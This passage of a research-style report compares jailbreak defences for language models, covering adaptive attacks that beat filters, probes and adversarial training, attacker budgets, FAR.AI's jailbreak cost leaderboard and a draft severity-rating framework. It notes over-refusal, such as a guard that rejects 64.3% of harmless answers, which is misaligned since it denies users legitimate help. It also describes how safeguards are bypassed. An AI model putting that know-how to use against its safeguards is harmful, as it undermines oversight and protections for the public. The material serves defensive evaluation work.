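| Fine-tuning to avoid the word | 100% | | At most 3.5% |
| Adversarial training | 99.3–100% | 100% | 0–8.7% |
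| Paraphrasing the prompt | 100% | 99.6–100% | 10.2–37.5% |
| Showing examples of refusals | 100% | 0–100% | 0–6.7% |
| Perplexity filter | 100% | 100% | 0–24.2% |

Adversarial training and the perplexity filter looked perfect against attacks prepared for another version of the model, but both failed against attacks adapted to them. The final scores don't show how much effort the attacks took. On one model, an automated search needed 100 steps to break the original, 500 after fine-tuning and 2,300 after adversarial training. Paraphrasing had a better final score than adversarial training on all three models, although Kim and colleagues got past paraphrasing with just a simple change.

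A filter can perfectly enforce a ban on the word "purple" by rejecting every answer that contains it, but there is no equally exact description of harmful help. When Kim and colleagues used the HarmBench classifier as an output filter, it rejected 64.3% of Llama 2's answers on SQuAD, an ordinary reading comprehension test.

Their experiments also show that a guard can get a perfect score by using the same tool as the benchmark's judge. DecodingTrust, a safety benchmark, uses Google's Perspective API to decide which answers are toxic. Filtering answers with the same API cut measured toxicity to zero for all five models tested. A fair comparison therefore needs a judge that none of the competing guards uses or learned from.

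Later defences did no better. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to get past 12 recent defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. The original papers for most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The new figures do not rank the defences, because they come from different tests. For example, the 100% success rate against circuit breakers comes from a test of harmful requests, while the 71% against a detector called PIGuard comes from a test of prompt injection. The researchers also assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much work it took.

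### What has to be equal

Researchers comparing defences need to fix how much the attacker can see of both the defence and the model. Even small signals matter, such as a detector's confidence score, which the attacker received in some of Nasr and colleagues' tests but an ordinary chatbot user would not see.

A query budget has to specify which queries count. Nasr and colleagues report that a standard GCG run takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to produce one 20-token suffix. Luo and Han allowed GCG 15 attempts per goal, but each attempt was a finished prompt found by searching on another model. This is realistic for an attacker who practises on an open-weight model, but the comparison is fair only if every attacker may do the same.

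The budget also has to specify whether the attacker may continue a conversation. Cisco, a networking company, tested 15 models with single prompts and with attackers that kept trying over several turns. Success rates ranged from 2.2% to 64.9% for single prompts and from 7.9% to 88.3% for conversations. The rates for Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Grok 4.1 Fast were more than 54 percentage points higher in conversations, while those for three Amazon Nova models were lower. A ranking based on single prompts would therefore have been misleading about how well the models resist persistent attackers.

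The same number of queries can require different amounts of computation against different defences. SmoothLLM with ten copies, for example, generates ten answers to every query. If the attacker pays a hosted service a fixed price per query, the provider does the extra computation. If the attacker runs the whole system on their own hardware, each attempt takes about ten times as much computation, and the defence will look stronger under a fixed computing budget. Researchers should report both the number of queries and the amount of computation, and decide beforehand which one to hold equal.

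People's time is harder to equalise because skill varies. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants. On a subset of the defences and scenarios, the participants together succeeded every time, while an automated search succeeded 69% of the time. This is good evidence that tests need human attackers, but it does not show that a person is more effective per hour than the search. A comparison of defences should give each one the same number of hours from people of similar experience, preferably assigned at random.

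Attackers should also get the same information about refusals from every defence, because a layered system is easier to break when the attacker can tell which layer refused. A retrained model has only one source of refusals, but a model behind a guard has two, and a distinctive error message may reveal which one refused. Using the same refusal text for every version keeps the message from revealing this.

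Researchers may still want to test layers separately to find out which one failed. *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* (2026) divides a model's safety mechanisms into four checkpoints by whether they act on the input or the output and whether they react to literal wording or intent. It uses 13 techniques, each aimed at one checkpoint. Such a test helps repair a system, but researchers should report its results separately from the success rate against the whole system.

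### The same access helps more against some defences

If every attacker gets the model's weights and full details of the defence, an attacker facing an adversarially trained model can calculate which changes to a prompt make a refusal less likely. An attacker facing a probe can calculate how a change affects both the answer and the probe's score using the same pass through the model. A separate guard model requires a second set of calculations, and a change that helps with one model may hurt with the other. The result of a vote over randomly altered copies of the prompt remains partly unpredictable even to an attacker who has all the code.

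Suppose the attackers can only send text and read replies. A probe then benefits greatly from secrecy, because the attackers can't see the activations it uses. A perplexity filter benefits less, because an attacker can estimate how unusual a prompt is with any public language model. Even with the same defences, this test would probably favour probes more than a full-access test would, such as the one that overturned JBShield's original results.

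Any level of attacker access favours some defences over others, so a comparison should include at least text-only access and access to the weights, and rank defences separately under each. Operators of hosted models can then rely more on the text-only results, and developers who release weights can use the results for attackers with weight access. External filters hardly belong in the ranking for open-weight models, since the attacker can leave them out.

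### Queries, hours and money

A single success rate shows what happened at one level of effort. Three other measures describe how much effort a jailbreak takes.

The number of vulnerabilities per thousand queries is easy to calculate from logs, and Anthropic used a similar rate to compare its classifier designs. But the measure gives a query that an expert spent an hour on the same weight as one of ten thousand that a script sends overnight. It also depends on whether two versions of one trick count as one vulnerability or two.

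The hours taken to find the first universal jailbreak include the time people spend thinking. Defences have to be compared on the same kind of harmful content, because in the UK AI Security Institute's tests Davies reported five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. A single first success is also a noisy measurement, because one lucky idea can save days. If nobody finds a jailbreak, we know only that finding one takes longer than the test lasted.

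Measuring an attacker's budget in money combines queries, computation and wages into one figure, which makes it easier to judge who could afford an attack. But that figure changes when a provider changes its prices, even if the defence stays the same. Many estimates also leave out wages, although skilled work may be the largest expense.

### FAR.AI's price for a jailbreak

FAR.AI used money as the main measure in its July 2026 leaderboard (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The group assembled 1,000 attacks at random from its collection of techniques, and one experienced tester specified another 500. It first tried each attack on a small sample of requests. The most successful attacks then faced 72 harmful requests in each of five domains, and had to succeed on at least 75% to count as universal.

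| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Average cost of finding one by random search | $58 | $278 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

The $14,200 is a statistical lower bound, not money that FAR.AI spent. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, the true share of working attacks could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. An attacker would then need at least 333 attempts on average to find one that works, and $14,200 is the estimated cost of those attempts. The bound is the same for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so it cannot show which is harder to break.

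The lower prices also depend on how they are calculated. The $58 and $278 figures are the search cost divided by the number of jailbreaks found. *AI Security Leaderboard* gives a second estimate that accounts for near-duplicates and for the tests an attacker would need to confirm that a jailbreak is reliable. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary, gives a cost of $24 for Grok 4.5 in cybersecurity, the model's weakest domain by the simpler method. The second method gives $206 for cybersecurity, making it the most expensive of the four domains in which random search found anything. The four models ranked in the same order under every setting Timm and colleagues tried, so the ranking is more reliable than the prices.

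On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. A skilled attacker would therefore need far fewer attempts, but the prices do not include the years it takes to acquire that skill. The prices also apply only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software.

The test was fair in that all the models faced the same attacks and harmful requests, and the automated judge missed similar shares of successful attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro (24.7%) and the earlier Grok 4.3 (23.0%) in a sample checked by people. But the attacks were fixed in advance. Timm and colleagues left out methods that revise a prompt in response to the target because these cost too much to run at this scale, so the zeros do not cover them.

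FAR.AI accessed every model through its provider's public interface, with all of the provider's protections running. The leaderboard therefore ranks whole systems, and the tests could not separate the effect of training from that of classifiers. Timm and colleagues credit the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences. This is plausible, but the four models also differ in size, abilities and training.

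The leaderboard's 360 requests are all harmful, so a system could block every biology question without hurting its ranking. Scale AI's Fortress does penalise over-refusal.

### Rating jailbreaks by severity

Measures of effort don't distinguish a jailbreak that reveals public information from one that helps an attacker do something new. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, addressed this in November 2026 with a draft Jailbreak Rating Framework. According to Kumari, the framework is meant to give developers a common way to measure attempts to bypass cybersecurity safeguards.

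Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four scores, each from zero to three. The first two in the table measure severity, and the other two measure how likely people are to find and use the jailbreak.

| Score | Zero | Three |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond what existing models or tools offer | About what the model could do without safeguards |
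| Capability scope | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack, without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to keep guiding the model | A novice can automate an attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Requires heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up and use it |

The scores add up to a rating from low to critical, but the capability gain score limits how much the other scores can change the rating. An easy jailbreak that works on many tasks still matters little under this scheme if other tools already do the same things. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak with a score of zero can still be harmful, but that ordinary policies and security ratings can deal with it. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

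These ratings could improve comparisons of defences. Suppose attackers find five jailbreaks against each of two systems. If those against the first system all score zero for capability gain and those against the second all score three, the first system has prevented much more harm, although the counts are equal.

However, the framework rates jailbreaks, not defences. A system with no highly rated jailbreaks may be secure, or few people may have tried to break it. As with Anthropic's own severity scale, a jailbreak's score can also fall because other tools have improved. To compare defences using these ratings, researchers would have to give attackers equal budgets against every defence and rate all the jailbreaks at the same time. They would also need a similar scale for other subjects, such as biology.

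### A design for comparing the four families

A comparison could start from one open-weight model with ordinary refusal training. Researchers would make a version for each family: one behind a windowed perplexity filter, one behind a guard that reads whole exchanges, one adversarially trained, and one with a probe on its activations. They could add a version with circuit breakers, since representation analysis also includes methods that retrain the model. They would also test combinations, such as the guard with the probe, and all four families together.

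Two controls would make the results easier to interpret. The original model would show how often attacks succeed without an added defence. A copy given extra refusal training without attacks in the training data would show how much of the benefit of adversarial training comes from the attacks.

The guard, the probe and the adversarially trained copy all learn from examples, so they should learn from the same harmful requests and known attacks. Otherwise the comparison would partly measure which defence had better training data. Researchers would keep some kinds of attack, such as multi-turn attacks and requests in less common languages, out of all the training data and report the results for these separately.

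The researchers would then match over-refusal by setting the filter, the guard and the probe to block the same extra share of harmless requests as the adversarially trained copy. They could bring the circuit-breaker copy close to that rate by training it more or less strongly. If a copy still refused far more harmless requests, they would report it at its own rate and compare it with detectors set to that same rate.

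The researchers would then test each version against an automated attacker, adapting the attacker to that version within fixed limits on queries and computing time. Teams of people would also attack each version for the same number of hours, with a full written description of the defence. The teams would take the versions in different orders, because people get better with practice. Separate rounds would cover attackers who can only send text and attackers who have the model's weights.

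The main result would be a curve for each version:

S(b) = goals reached with effort of at most b / all goals

The budget b could be measured in queries, hours or money. Suppose attackers achieve 10% of their goals against the guard within 100 queries and 70% within 10,000, compared with 25% and 40% against the adversarially trained copy. The guard is then better against casual users, but the trained copy is better against persistent attackers. A success rate at only one of these budgets would hide this. Real safeguards may well behave this way. According to iAfrica, Gray Swan's tracker showed that protections against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

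Existing studies already meet many of these requirements separately.

| Part of the design | Study that comes closest | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| One model with defences from several families | Alotaibi and Ahmed | Stronger safeguards, since most of theirs changed few answers |
| Matched over-refusal | The original circuit-breaker paper | Attacks designed to evade its probes |
| Equal numbers of attempts | Luo and Han | Adaptive attacks, retrained models and probes |
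| Adaptive attackers, both automated and human | Nasr and colleagues | Equal budgets and a shared benchmark |
| Attack types kept out of training | CHASE and MixAT | Guards and probes trained on the same attacks |
| Hours to a universal jailbreak | *Constitutional Classifiers++* | The same protected model behind both classifier designs |
| Cost in money | Timm and colleagues | Separate results for each defence, and adaptive attacks |

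The human tests would be the hardest part to pay for, because attackers rarely succeed against strong defences and testers would need many hours to find enough successes. Anthropic's comparison of two classifier designs produced only 15 high-risk vulnerabilities. If one version were twice as vulnerable as another, researchers would need about 70 independent vulnerabilities across the two to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Counting every harmful goal that attackers reach, as well as universal jailbreaks, would provide more data from the same hours of work.
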